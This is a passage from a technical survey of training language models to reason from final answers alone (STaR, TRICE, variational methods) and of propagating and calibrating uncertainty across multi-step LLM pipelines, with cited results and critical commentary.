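Training therefore makes each chain of reasoning more probable, with a weight equal to the probability that this chain produced the known answer.

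In the earlier problem, 16 people share four batches of two dozen cookies and get six each. A model might write one of two chains. The sound chain multiplies 4 by 24 and divides by the number of people, but the model makes an arithmetic mistake one time in ten. The faulty chain divides 24 cookies by four batches, which also gives six. With 12 people, the right answer would be eight, but the faulty chain would still give six.

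| Chain | Probability before training | Posterior, 12 people | Posterior, 16 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.3 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Faulty | 0.7 | 0 | 0.72 |

On the 12-person problem, training moves all the weight to the sound chain. On the 16-person problem, it slightly favours the faulty chain, which always reaches the correct answer, six, while the sound chain does so only nine times in ten. The objective rewards any chain that reaches the right answer, so only questions where the two methods give different answers can correct the mistake.

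In practice, models sometimes jump to the right answer without a valid derivation. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports that the number of such solutions fell from 175 to 50 when the reward scored the reasoning as well as the answer.

### STaR as approximate expectation-maximization

The simplest way to sample from the posterior is to let the model write a chain and discard it if the answer is wrong. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, built a training loop on this idea:

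1. The model writes reasoning and an answer for every training question.
2. For each question it gets wrong, the program reveals the right answer as a hint and asks for reasoning that leads to it.
3. The program keeps the reasoning that ends in the right answer, removes the hints, and fine-tunes the original model on what remains.
4. The new model repeats the process until accuracy stops rising.

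Steps 1 and 2 fill in the missing reasoning and step 3 refits the model, as in expectation-maximization. The match is only approximate because STaR takes one nearly deterministic chain per question instead of random samples, doesn't correct for hinted reasoning coming from a different distribution, and drops questions with no successful chain.

GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, after training with STaR. It scored 68.8% with STaR but no hints, and 60.0% after training to answer directly. On GSM8K, it scored 10.7% with STaR and 5.8% with direct training.

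Random guessing gets about 20% of CommonsenseQA questions right, so bad reasoning often passes a filter that checks only the final answer. Some of the reasoning that passed merely asserted that the chosen answer had the property in the question. Sampling at a higher temperature produced more correct answers with incorrect reasoning, and training on them produced worse models. Still, in a small study of questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training, crowdworkers tended to prefer the trained model's reasoning.

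### Hard questions and TRICE

This kind of filtering can also let easy questions dominate. If a model solves one question in 90% of its samples and another in 1%, training on every correct sample gives the first question 90 times as much influence. This amounts to maximizing p(a* | q) itself, whose gradient is p(a* | q) times the gradient of its logarithm. Maximizing the logarithm instead removes that factor, so the posterior weights for each question add up to 1, however hard the question is.

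*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gets close to the logarithm by dividing each question's total gradient by the number of correct samples instead of the number of all samples. The paper starts from the series

log p = −Σ_k (1 − p)^k / k

and proves that, with N samples, the new average follows the gradient of the first N terms. Ordinary reinforcement learning follows only the first term, however many samples it draws. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) likewise finds that rejection sampling can optimize something close to the logarithm. Whether a filtering method neglects hard questions therefore depends on how it weights the chains that pass.

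Even with the logarithm, a question contributes nothing if all its samples fail. Phan and colleagues dealt with this in TRICE by keeping one chain in memory for each question. The first chain is usually written with the answer as a hint. Each time training returns to the question, the current model writes a new chain without the hint. If the new chain reaches the right answer, it replaces the stored one. The model then trains on the stored chain if it is correct.

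This is a Metropolis-Hastings sampler, like the one in power sampling. If the model itself supplies the proposals, the acceptance probability simplifies to

min{1, p(a* | new z, q) / p(a* | old z, q)}

When a chain either states the right answer or doesn't, the method accepts every correct proposal and rejects every wrong one. If the model solves a question 1% of the time, the question's stored chain is replaced only about once every 100 visits, but the question contributes to training throughout. The drawback is that, as the model changes, the stored chain may no longer be typical of the chains it produces.

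TRICE also uses a control variate, a term with an average of zero that reduces random variation in the gradient. It scales down the update after a correct proposal and lowers the probability of a wrong one. As the model approaches perfect accuracy on the training questions, the variance of the gradient approaches zero.

The experiments used PaLM 2-M, a Google model from 2023, and are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers trained a set of vectors placed before the prompt and left the model's weights unchanged. The table shows percent accuracy on GSM8K and on 27 reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard.

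| Training method | BIG-Bench Hard, greedy | BIG-Bench Hard, vote of 40 | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, vote of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 62.0 | 62.1 | 53.5 | 60.1 |
| Rejection sampling, four chains per question | 64.6 | 65.3 | 77.9 | 87.0 |
| TRICE without control variate | 67.8 | 68.0 | 72.8 | 81.5 |
| TRICE with control variate | 72.8 | 73.1 | 74.7 | 82.3 |

TRICE found correct reasoning for 98.8% of the GSM8K training questions, compared with 80.2% for STaR, which supports the argument about neglected questions. But plain rejection sampling did best on GSM8K, even though the paper's discussion says TRICE outperformed it. Training on human-written reasoning reached only 58.6% on GSM8K with greedy decoding.

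### Training a whole workflow

STaR and TRICE train a single stretch of reasoning. *Type-Compliant Adaptation Cascades* (Lin, Peng and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to workflows with several model calls and ordinary code between them. In one of its programs for solving word problems, the first call turns the question into a list of reasoning steps, the second turns the list into an arithmetic expression, and a Python function evaluates the expression.

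Every intermediate value has a type, such as "list of strings" or "arithmetic expression", and a parser rejects text that doesn't match its type. Each model call has its own adaptor, a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen language model. The adaptors have between 0.6 and 1.4 million parameters, so the steps can specialise without separate copies of a model with billions of parameters.

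The training algorithm, TACSTaR, generalizes STaR. It runs the workflow on a training question and keeps the whole trace if the final answer is right. Otherwise, it runs an untrained version of the workflow with the right answer included in the input. It then trains each adaptor on that adaptor's step of the successful traces. This trains every call using the known final answers, without labels for the reasoning or the expressions.

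An amortized version adds a second trained workflow for cases where the untrained fallback also fails. This workflow learns to propose sub-answers from the question and the answer together, and importance weights bring its proposals closer to the posterior. The second workflow came closer to the posterior than the fallback in seven of the nine languages tested, but was clearly worse in Chinese.

### What the types do to the normalizing constant

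If x is the input to a call and y its output, the program gives the step the score

p̃(y | x) = p(y | x) if y has the required type, and 0 otherwise

The score of a trace is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The scores of all valid traces add up to Z, the probability that a run passes every type check. If the first call produces valid output with probability 0.9, and the second does so with probability 0.8 whatever the first one wrote, then Z is 0.72 and a run fails with probability 0.28. The distribution over valid traces is unnormalized because its total is below 1.

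A proper likelihood would divide each score by Z:

log p(trace) = log p̃(trace) − log Z

Estimating the gradient of log Z takes a lot of computation, so Lin and colleagues leave it out and maximize log p̃, which equals log p(trace) + log Z. This trains the workflow both to fit the data and to produce outputs of the right types. The score of a valid trace is the model's ordinary probability for that text, so the update is ordinary fine-tuning on traces that passed the checks.

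The omitted gradient is provably at most 2G(1 − Z), where G is an upper bound on the size of the gradient of a trace's log-probability. The bound is 0.56G at Z = 0.72 and 0.01G at Z = 0.995. For the seven-billion-parameter Gemma model on mathematics problems, the parsing failure rate fell from 83.0% after the first round of training to 1.0% after the second. By the ninth round, the estimated Z was about 0.995, averaged over the languages that were still training.

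A second theorem states that maximizing p̃ finds the same parameters as maximizing the proper likelihood if the best parameters never produce invalid output. A language model normally gives every string a nonzero probability, so this condition can hold only approximately.

A type check is a hard factor that checks only the form of a sub-answer. In the director example, a type for personal names would accept all three directors, so Z could reach 1 while the program named the wrong director. Developers can put stricter tests into the parser, including a judgement by another model, but the experiments used types that describe structure.

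At run time, the workflow also retries each call until the output parses or it runs out of attempts. This distorts the distribution in the same way as masking, but the distortion becomes small as Z approaches 1.

### Results against prompt optimization

The main comparison is with DSPy, a framework that improves a workflow by searching for better instructions and worked examples for its prompts. Each task had 100 training examples (100 per language for MGSM). The table gives the best result for each approach, in percent.

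| Task | Model | DSPy | Trained workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA (questions about financial reports) | Gemma 7B | 0.7 | 9.7 |
| FinQA | Gemma 2 27B | 12.7 | 34.0 |
| FinQA | Qwen3 8B | 12.0 | 24.7 |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | Gemma 7B | 36.5 | 62.6 |
| MuSR | Gemma 2 27B | 51.5 | 65.0 |
| MuSR | Qwen3 8B | 61.5 | 63.7 |
| MGSM (word problems in nine languages) | Gemma 7B | 1.6 | 27.3 |
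| MGSM | Gemma 2 27B | 81.9 | 82.2 |
| MGSM with answers as expressions | Gemma 2 27B | 57.1 | 75.9 |

The trained workflows used 32 samples per question, while DSPy normally used one. To test whether this explained the gap on FinQA, Lin and colleagues gave DSPy a longer prompt search and votes of up to 500 samples. Its accuracy never exceeded 14.3%, even with about nine times as much computation at test time. On MGSM with the larger Gemma model, the trained workflows led by only about three questions out of 1,080, so training had no clear benefit over a good prompt.

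On FinQA, the untrained workflow scored 13.0% with the larger Gemma model, about the same as DSPy, so training accounts for nearly all the improvement. (The paper gives the trained score as both 34.0% and 36.0%.) Some of the other gains came from the workflow's own prompts and structure. On MGSM with expressions, the untrained workflow scored 69.5%, about two-thirds of the way from DSPy's score to the trained one.

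HotPotQA, a set of multi-hop questions, is closer to the director example. A trained workflow with a reasoning step scored 32.0%, below the 34.0% of a model trained to answer directly. Amortized training raised the workflow's score to 34.0%, and a workflow that drafted an answer and then revised it reached 39.0%. These differences are weak evidence because the test had only 100 questions. Amortized training helped more on FinQA, where accuracy rose from 36.0% to 41.7%.

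The comparison leaves out newer prompt optimizers such as *GEPA* (2025). Developers can also optimize both prompts and weights. *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (2025) describes optimizing the prompts first and then training the weights, using only a score for the program's final output.

### Variational training

Waiting for a model to solve a hard question by chance is inefficient, as *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) points out. Variational methods train a second distribution, r(z | q, a*), to propose reasoning after seeing the answer. For any such distribution,

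log p(a* | q) ≥ E_r[ log p(a* | z, q) ] − KL( r(z | q, a*) ‖ p(z | q) )

The first term is high when the proposed reasoning leads to the right answer. The second, a KL divergence, penalizes reasoning that the model would be unlikely to write without the hint. The two sides are equal when r is the true posterior.

Phan and colleagues tried a related method before TRICE, but its importance weights favoured short texts over long ones, until the models wrote no reasoning at all. When careful tuning prevented this, the hinted model wrote the same reasoning as the unhinted one and added the right answer at the end.

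Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) changed both parts in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*. They trained the hinted model on reasoning that the original model wrote without a hint, weighted by how often that reasoning leads to a right answer, which discourages pasting. They also replaced the ratio of the two models' probabilities with its per-token average, which makes the weights usable but no longer exact. If the ratio is 0.99 for every token, the ordinary weight is 0.37 after 100 tokens and 0.00004 after 1,000, while the per-token average is 0.99 for both.

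Starting from Qwen3-4B-Base, the method averaged 55.7% on five mathematics tests, compared with 51.4% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same dataset. Without the hint, the average was 48.2%, so the gain over fine-tuning depended on seeing the answer. With the eight-billion-parameter version, the method averaged 62.8% and fine-tuning averaged 58.5%.

The dataset includes reasoning written by stronger models, so these results don't reflect learning from final answers alone. Also, although the objective averages over many chains, the program in the main experiments kept only the highest-weighted of eight new responses per question, alongside the original one.

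### The whole distribution or only its peak

In theory, the logarithm should improve the whole distribution over root answers. Consider a group of questions that the model can't tell apart, where answer A is right in 60% of cases and B in 40%. If the model gives A probability p, the two objectives are

- log-likelihood: 0.6 × log p + 0.4 × log(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.6
- expected accuracy: 0.6 × p + 0.4 × (1 − p), which is highest at p = 1

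The first gives the true frequencies, while the second puts all the probability on the more common answer. But this advantage holds only if the model can't memorize its training questions. Each training question has one recorded answer, and a model that has memorized it maximizes both objectives by giving it probability 1. Memorization is a real risk with 100 examples, and Phan and colleagues found that STaR had nearly memorized its own reasoning on most of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks.

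The accuracy scores mostly measure the top answer, so they can't show which of these happened. Zhou and colleagues also measured how often at least one of several samples was right, and their method's lead on difficult tests grew with the number of samples. This suggests that training preserved useful alternatives, but not that it gave them the correct probabilities.

Neither Phan and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues measured calibration. To choose a root answer, Lin and colleagues usually score each candidate by adding up the model's probabilities for the sampled traces that reach it. Like the weighted vote in the self-consistency experiments, this counts probable traces twice, once in the sampling and again in the sum, so the totals are poor estimates of each answer's marginal probability.

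For the multiple-choice questions in MuSR, they instead estimated the probability of each permitted answer and rescaled the estimates to add up to 1. The larger Gemma model's accuracy rose from 51.6% to 65.0%. Nearly all of the gain came from one of the three question types, where accuracy rose from 41.7% to 80.0%. The trained workflow evidently contained information about the alternatives that was missing from its usual output.

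*EpiCaR* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration after STaR training, using the probability that a model answers "yes" when asked whether its solution is correct. For Qwen3-4B, accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 40.7% to 43.2%, but the expected calibration error rose from 0.093 to 0.273. For five other models, the error changed by at most 0.023 in either direction, so the paper's description of a substantial loss of calibration fits its results for only one of the six models.

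Yeom and colleagues then trained the models to judge their wrong solutions as well as their right ones. This reduced the error to 0.137 for Qwen3-4B but raised it from 0.124 after STaR to 0.297 for the 1.7-billion-parameter version. In both experiments, the confidence refers to one finished solution. A later call would also need probabilities for the alternatives, and a calibrated "yes" to one director doesn't determine how to divide the remaining probability among the others.

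## Passing uncertainty up a tree of sub-questions

The director example is a chain, because each step needs only the answer before it, but many questions branch. *Probabilistic Tree-of-thought Reasoning for Answering Knowledge-intensive Complex Questions* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of whether the director of *Two Weeks With Pay* or the director of *Chhailla Babu* was born first. A program has to identify both directors, find their dates of birth and compare them, so the sub-questions form a tree with the comparison at its root.

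An early mistake in one branch can reach the root. *GRASP* (2026) describes a program that answers sub-questions in order and commits to one answer for each. The paper lists as a limitation that the program can't revisit a sub-answer, so a wrong one affects every later step. A program that tracks uncertainty must combine the uncertainty from several branches, and the right way to do so depends on whether errors in those branches tend to occur together.

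### Dependence between sub-answers

Suppose the root answer depends on two sub-answers, each right with probability 0.9. The table gives the probability that the root answer is right.

| | Errors are independent | Sub-answers always fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Root needs both | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Either is enough | 0.99 | 0.90 |

If ρ is the correlation between the two errors, the probabilities in between are

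- root needs both: 0.81 + 0.09ρ
- either is enough: 0.99 − 0.09ρ

Assuming independence therefore makes a program's estimate of the root's accuracy too low when the root needs every sub-answer and too high when any one sub-answer is enough. When either of two sub-answers is enough, independence implies that both fail once in 100 questions, but they may both fail once in 10. The underestimate grows with the size of the tree. If the root needs ten sub-answers, each with a 0.9 chance of being correct, independence gives 0.35, while the true figure is 0.9 if they all fail together.

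Sub-answers can fail together because they rely on the same earlier sub-answer, their searches returned the same misleading document, or the model has a gap in its knowledge. Such a gap can also produce the same mistake in repeated samples of a single question. A shared sub-answer is the easiest case to handle. Suppose two branches start from the same director's name, which is right with probability 0.9, and each branch is right exactly when the name is. Multiplying the branches' probabilities gives 0.81 as the chance that both are right. Combining the branches separately for each possible name, then summing over the names, gives the correct 0.9. The 2006 pipeline preserved this dependence by sampling complete traces. Doing the same for a misleading document would require treating the document as a random variable too.

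### Three scores for one retrieval pipeline

In *Bayesian Uncertainty Propagation for Agentic RAG Pipelines*, Donaldson, Walker and colleagues (2026) combined the uncertainties of three steps. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches for documents and gives them to the model before it answers. In their pipeline, a planner prepares the Wikipedia search, an evaluator decides whether the evidence is sufficient, and a generator writes the answer.

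The program draws ten samples per step by default. To measure uncertainty in the planner and evaluator, it converts each text into a list of numbers that represents a point, with similar meanings close together. It then computes the Wasserstein distance between the output the pipeline used and the new samples, which is roughly how far one set of points has to move to match the other. A large distance means the model could easily have written something with a different meaning. For the generator, the program uses P(True), the probability that the model replies "yes" when asked whether its answer is correct.

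A Bayesian network then combines the three scores. Each step is either OK or a failure, and the overall result is OK only if all three steps are. Donaldson and colleagues call this an OR gate, since any one failure is enough to cause an overall failure. Writing u for the failure probability of each step, and treating the steps as independent, the rule is

P(overall failure) = 1 − (1 − u_planner) × (1 − u_evaluator) × (1 − u_generator)

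If three steps each have a failure probability of 0.3, the overall failure probability is 0.66. Anything above 0.5 counts as a failure in the study, so the program would flag this answer even though each step passes on its own.

The experiments used GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4.1-Nano on 200 questions from StrategyQA and 200 from HotpotQA. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and HotpotQA has multi-hop questions whose answers are mostly names or short phrases. The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

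| AUROC | Planner | Evaluator | Generator | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.414 | 0.480 | 0.588 | 0.559 |
| StrategyQA, GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.470 | 0.468 | 0.621 | 0.608 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.621 | 0.612 | 0.699 | 0.716 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.592 | 0.537 | 0.715 | 0.724 |

Calibration differed even more between the benchmarks.

| | ECE, generator | ECE, combined | Brier, generator | Brier, combined |
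|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.370 | 0.481 | 0.391 | 0.483 |
| StrategyQA, GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.423 | 0.494 | 0.425 | 0.482 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.250 | 0.138 | 0.278 | 0.202 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.274 | 0.112 | 0.280 | 0.179 |

### Why combining the scores helped on only one benchmark

On StrategyQA, the planner's and evaluator's scores were close to random, and the gate gave them as much influence as the generator's. For example, the generator might give a lower failure probability to a right answer (0.3) than to a wrong one (0.4), while the planner happens to give 0.4 to the right answer and 0.1 to the wrong one. The combined failure probabilities are then 0.58 for the right answer and 0.46 for the wrong one, which reverses the generator's correct ranking.

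On HotpotQA, all three steps did better than chance, and the combined score ranked answers slightly better than the generator's score alone, but its AUROC leads were only 0.017 and 0.010. With 200 questions, an AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04. Comparing two scores on the same questions removes some of that noise, but the advantage is still too small to be certain.

The calibration results, which look like much stronger evidence, may mainly reflect the difficulty of the benchmarks. The paper doesn't report plain accuracy, but its figures for accuracy after rejecting doubtful answers suggest that the models got somewhat more than half of the StrategyQA questions right and only 25% to 30% of the HotpotQA questions. A program that gave every answer a failure probability of 0.9 would have an ECE and a Brier score of 0.45 if 45% of its answers were wrong. If 75% were wrong, its ECE would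 fall to 0.15 and its Brier score to 0.21. These scores are close to the pattern in the table, even though such a program uses no information about individual questions. The gate is pessimistic by design, so its failure estimates should be less wrong on a harder benchmark.

The form of the answer probably matters too. The gate treats any failed step as a failure of the root answer, but a program can still get a yes-or-no question right by luck, which is much rarer when the answer is a person's name. If all the steps are sound in half the runs, and the root answer is a coin flip in the rest, the root answer is right 75% of the time, while the gate gives 50%.

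Multiplying the scores also counts some uncertainty twice. The program gets P(True) after the pipeline has finished, so this score should already reflect any uncertainty about the plan and the evidence. If a well-calibrated generator gives 0.7, the answer has a 70% chance of being right. Multiplying by 0.8 for the planner and 0.8 for the evaluator lowers this to about 0.45 without good reason.

Donaldson and colleagues suggest recalibrating the generator's score on separate questions and replacing the gate with a "noisy-OR", which would learn how much weight to give each step. They consider the noisy-OR the most important improvement. They also suggest that excessive caution may be acceptable in their intended application, maintaining offshore wind turbines, where missing an error can be worse than a false alarm.

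### Allowing for errors that a later step rejects

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, use a version of the noisy-OR in programs where several agents exchange messages. If a step has its own failure probability u, and its inputs have failure probabilities r₁, r₂ and so on, its total risk is

r = 1 − (1 − u) × Π_i (1 − α_i × r_i)

where α_i is the probability that the step accepts input i when that input is wrong. Suppose u is 0.05 and the only input has a failure probability of 0.5. If the step always accepts its input, the total risk is 0.525. If it accepts only 20% of wrong inputs, the risk is 0.145. The program doesn't know which inputs are wrong, so it asks the model to report how far it accepted each message and uses that as a substitute for α.

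The formula assumes that errors from different inputs are independent of one another and of the step's own errors. If a step accepts everything, makes no mistakes itself, and has two inputs that are each wrong with probability 0.1, the formula gives a risk of 0.19. But if the two inputs are always wrong together, the true risk is 0.1, as in the opening example.

The tests covered mathematics, programming and medical questions, with four agents arranged in a sequence, a hierarchy or a decentralized group. Adding the formula to an existing measure of single-step uncertainty raised the AUROC for the final answer in 52 of the 54 main comparisons. With Qwen3-8B on medical questions, the AUROC rose from 0.754 to 0.842 in the sequential arrangement. The tests measured how well the scores rank answers, but not whether the scores are calibrated.

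*Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that under such a rule, an error in an input can only increase the risk of the step that receives it. A careful step can have a lower risk than its inputs, but good inputs never bring its risk below u, even if they contain the exact fact the model was missing.

### ProbTree: choosing one answer at each node

In ProbTree, the program by Cao and colleagues, the model first writes out the whole tree of sub-questions. The program then works from the simplest questions up to the root. For each question it can obtain an answer in three ways:

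- from the model's own knowledge
- from retrieved paragraphs
- from the answers to the sub-questions, if there are any

Each answer comes with an explanation, and its confidence is the average log-probability of the words in that explanation. The program keeps the answer with the highest confidence and discards the others, so it commits at every node. For an answer built from n sub-answers, it averages the explanation's score with the scores of the sub-answers and a score for the way the model split the question:

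s = (s_split + s₁ + … + s_n + s_explanation) / (n + 2)

One question asked for the father-in-law of Philip III of Navarre. Using retrieved paragraphs, the model confused Philip's wife with another woman in the same texts and answered Charles III of Navarre, with a score of −0.101. Using the sub-answers, it correctly answered Louis X of France, with a score of −0.033. These scores correspond to average probabilities per word of about 0.90 and 0.97.

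ProbTree doesn't assume independence, because its average isn't the probability that the answer is right. Suppose an answer depends on two sub-answers, one of them has a score equivalent to 0.5, and everything else is certain. The average is then equivalent to 0.5^(1/4), or 0.84. If the sub-answer had a 0.5 chance of being right, an answer that depends on it would be unlikely to have a 0.84 chance. ProbTree only needs the average for choosing between candidates, and it is still useful for that.

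The researchers tested ProbTree with GPT-3 on 500 questions from each of three multi-hop datasets. They scored the answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer.

| Method | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best comparable earlier method | 60.2 | 34.2 | 66.6 |
| ProbTree | 64.1 | 41.5 | 71.8 |
| ProbTree, choosing among the three answers at random | 53.2 | 25.0 | 52.0 |
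| ProbTree, voting over 15 samples instead of using confidence | 63.0 | 40.7 | 70.1 |
| ProbTree, without combining sub-answers | 63.9 | 34.8 | 65.1 |

On HotpotQA, ProbTree also used snippets from Google. Without them, it scored 62.6. Choosing answers by confidence worked clearly better than choosing at random and slightly better than voting, with far fewer calls. Removing the score for the split changed F1 by only 0.2 points on each dataset.

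The tree also helped the program recover from a bad sub-question. One question was which Canadian band released "Counterparts" and had a drummer in a hall of fame. A version that answered a sequence of sub-questions ended with the drummer, Neil Peart. ProbTree generated the same bad sub-question, but it returned to the original question at the root and answered Rush.

In a sample of 150 errors, inaccurate confidence was the main cause of 6% to 16%, depending on the dataset. Cao and colleagues did not measure calibration. On HotpotQA, the average score was −0.109 for fully correct answers and −0.176 for completely wrong ones, so the scores contain some information about correctness but can't be read directly as the probability that an answer is right.

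### UProp: a step's own uncertainty and what it inherits

Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, divide the uncertainty of a step into two parts. They measure it by entropy, which is 0 if one answer is certain and 1 bit if two answers are equally likely. For a chain of two steps, with sub-answer z and root answer a, the division is

H(a) = H(a | z) + I(a; z)

H(a | z) is the uncertainty about a that would remain on average if z were known. The mutual information I(a; z) is how much knowing z would reduce the uncertainty about a on average, so it measures the uncertainty that the root answer inherits from the sub-answer. In the director example, the birthplace has an entropy of 0.99 bits. About 0.53 bits come from uncertainty about where a given director was born, and the other 0.46 come from not knowing who the director is.

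Computing the inherited uncertainty exactly would require exploring every combination of earlier decisions. UProp instead samples ten complete traces. At each step, it draws ten candidate decisions and randomly picks one to continue with. It estimates the inherited uncertainty from how closely the other candidates resemble the chosen one, using a simple text comparison.

This estimate depends only on the spread of the earlier decisions. If D1, D2 and D3 had all been born in France, the choice of director would add no uncertainty about the birthplace, but UProp would still count the disagreement over the name. Conversely, two similar names can belong to people born in different countries. The method assumes that similar earlier decisions lead to similar distributions over later ones, which is more reasonable for search commands than for names. It doesn't assume that successive steps are independent,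 since it samples each step in the context of the previous ones. It was designed for chains, so it has no rule for joining two branches.

Duan and colleagues tested UProp with five models on StrategyQA and a set of Linux operating system tasks. UProp's average AUROC on StrategyQA was 0.628, compared with 0.597 for the best alternative, which combined the uncertainties of single steps. On the Linux tasks, it was 0.771, compared with 0.748. Removing the inherited uncertainty lowered the AUROC on the Linux tasks by 4.4 to 6.7 points, and removing each step's own uncertainty lowered it by 1.1 to 7.4 points. UProp returns an uncertainty score rather than a probability, so these experiments could not test calibration.

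### A workflow for insurance risk

In *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks*, Custers and Aslansefat (2026) apply a gate like that of Donaldson and colleagues to a program that predicts insurance claims. Separate agents prepare the data, build a statistical model, review the work and explain the results. The program takes the average log-probability of the words each agent writes and uses earlier runs to convert it into a probability of success. The whole workflow succeeds with probability 0.99 if the modelling, review and explanation all succeed, and 0.01 otherwise.

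In practice, the network comes close to assuming that these three agents fail independently. With Llama 2, their average scores were 0.91, 0.91 and 0.88, which multiply to 0.73, the same as the average for the whole workflow. (The paper's tables label these figures "uncertainty", but higher values mean more certainty.)

Raising the temperature reduced the reported chance of success. It was 87.1% when every agent used a temperature of 0.2, 59.2% when every agent used 0.7, and 42.8% when one agent used 1.2 and the others stayed at 0.7. These results confirm that the network responds to less predictable wording, but they don't test whether 42.8% of workflows with the last settings would succeed.

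A more informative test used 20 deliberately altered datasets, with problems such as missing values and false claim numbers. The table compares the results with those from ten runs on the original data. Prediction error is root mean square error, so lower is better.

| Model | Certainty, original | Certainty, altered | Prediction error, original | Prediction error, altered | Altered datasets detected |
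|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 1.07 | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 1.02 | 90% |

The predictions became worse, but the certainty scores hardly changed. Llama 2 had the highest certainty and missed the most problems. With Qwen2.5, a dataset with severe errors in the claim numbers got a certainty of 0.61, slightly above the average for the original data. An agent can write fluent, predictable text about bad data, so the probabilities of its words are weak evidence that the data are sound. Custers and Aslansefat say that the network monitors uncertainty and doesn't prove that the output is correct.

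Dependence matters here because the reviewing agent is meant to catch the other agents' mistakes. If the modelling agent is right 90% of the time and the reviewer catches 90% of its errors, 1% of the results contain an undetected error. If both agents use the same language model and overlook the same problems, the figure could be as high as 10%. A network that tracks only the agents' confidence can't distinguish between these cases.

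### Sampling sub-answers and rerunning the root

Combining confidence scores is different from marginalizing. In the director example, multiplying the confidences gives France 0.36, while its marginal probability is 0.445. A low combined score can give a user reason to doubt France, but finding that Italy is the better answer requires asking the second question again with the other directors.

Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, do this for whole graphs of sub-questions. Their program asks each starting sub-question ten times and groups matching answers. It then asks each later question ten times for every observed combination of the sub-answers it depends on. The probability of a root answer y is

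p(y) = Σ Π_i p(a_i | the sub-answers that a_i depends on)

where the product covers every question in the graph, including the root, and the sum runs over all combinations of sub-answers. This is the sum from the director example, extended to branches. It correctly handles two branches that share an earlier sub-answer. But it assumes that the graph contains every dependence, so it misses errors that two branches share because of the same misleading paragraph.

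The main test used Llama-3.1-70B on 2,417 questions from MuSiQue, with the correct graph supplied. The smoothing in the last row adds one imaginary observation to every candidate answer. If all ten samples agree on an answer and two others are possible, that answer's probability becomes 11/13, or about 0.85, instead of 1.

| Method | Exactly right | AUROC | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting over ten complete chains of thought | 57.2% | 0.766 | 0.161 | 0.220 |
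| Sampling and rerunning | 56.8% | 0.795 | 0.206 | 0.225 |
| Sampling and rerunning, with smoothing | 56.8% | 0.790 | 0.147 | 0.207 |

Rerunning the later questions therefore improved the ranking of the answers but not the number that were correct. Without smoothing, it was also less well calibrated than voting, partly because ten samples are too few to estimate each conditional probability. The smoothed version had the best calibration, but the researchers compared several amounts of smoothing on the same test questions, which may make its calibration look slightly better than it is.

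The method also needed about 41 replies per question, compared with ten for voting, and the number grows quickly with the number of combinations. Its F1 was higher than voting's on questions with two or three steps, but lower on those with four (0.499 compared with 0.577). Liu, Fu and Wu think that wrong sub-answers are carried forward in the larger graphs. The instructions may make this worse, because they require the model to accept the earlier sub-answers as given and to answer even if these conflict with the documents. A wrong director therefore always gets a birthplace and keeps its full weight, as when masking rules out the reply "unknown".

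With Qwen3-32B, voting did better than rerunning on every measure, including AUROC (0.776 versus 0.756). Errors in the graph also hurt performance. On 446 questions where Llama had drawn a usable but incorrect graph, replacing the correct connections with Llama's lowered F1 from 0.657 to 0.599. When the prompt merely described the graph, the same replacement lowered F1 by only 0.002, because the model could ignore a wrong connection.

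## Whether the reported probabilities match how often answers are right

Few researchers whose programs report a probability for the root answer checked whether it was accurate. Probabilities from particle filters depend on scorers that are often badly calibrated, and those from tree methods depend on how errors in different branches are correlated. Even exact marginalization would only recover the probability the model assigns to the answer, which may be inaccurate. The vote share, which estimates that probability, is the easiest to check, and several groups tested it in 2025 and 2026.

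### When vote shares are calibrated

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and compared the largest group's share of the answers with how often that group was right. They ran more than 650 experiments on mathematics and factual questions, using models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence, and small models were as well calibrated as large ones.

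The explanation they propose comes from the way base models learn. Suppose there are two possible answers to each of a group of questions, and the model gives its favourite a probability of 0.7 when it is right only 60% of the time. The average training loss is

−(0.6 × log 0.7 + 0.4 × log 0.3) = 0.696

Lowering the probability to 0.6 would reduce the loss to 0.673, so training should lead to this adjustment. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment lowers its loss. To make the adjustment, though, the model must estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. They tested this by training small add-ons to predict a model's answers from the question alone. Models whose answers were easy for the add-ons to learn to predict were also better calibrated.

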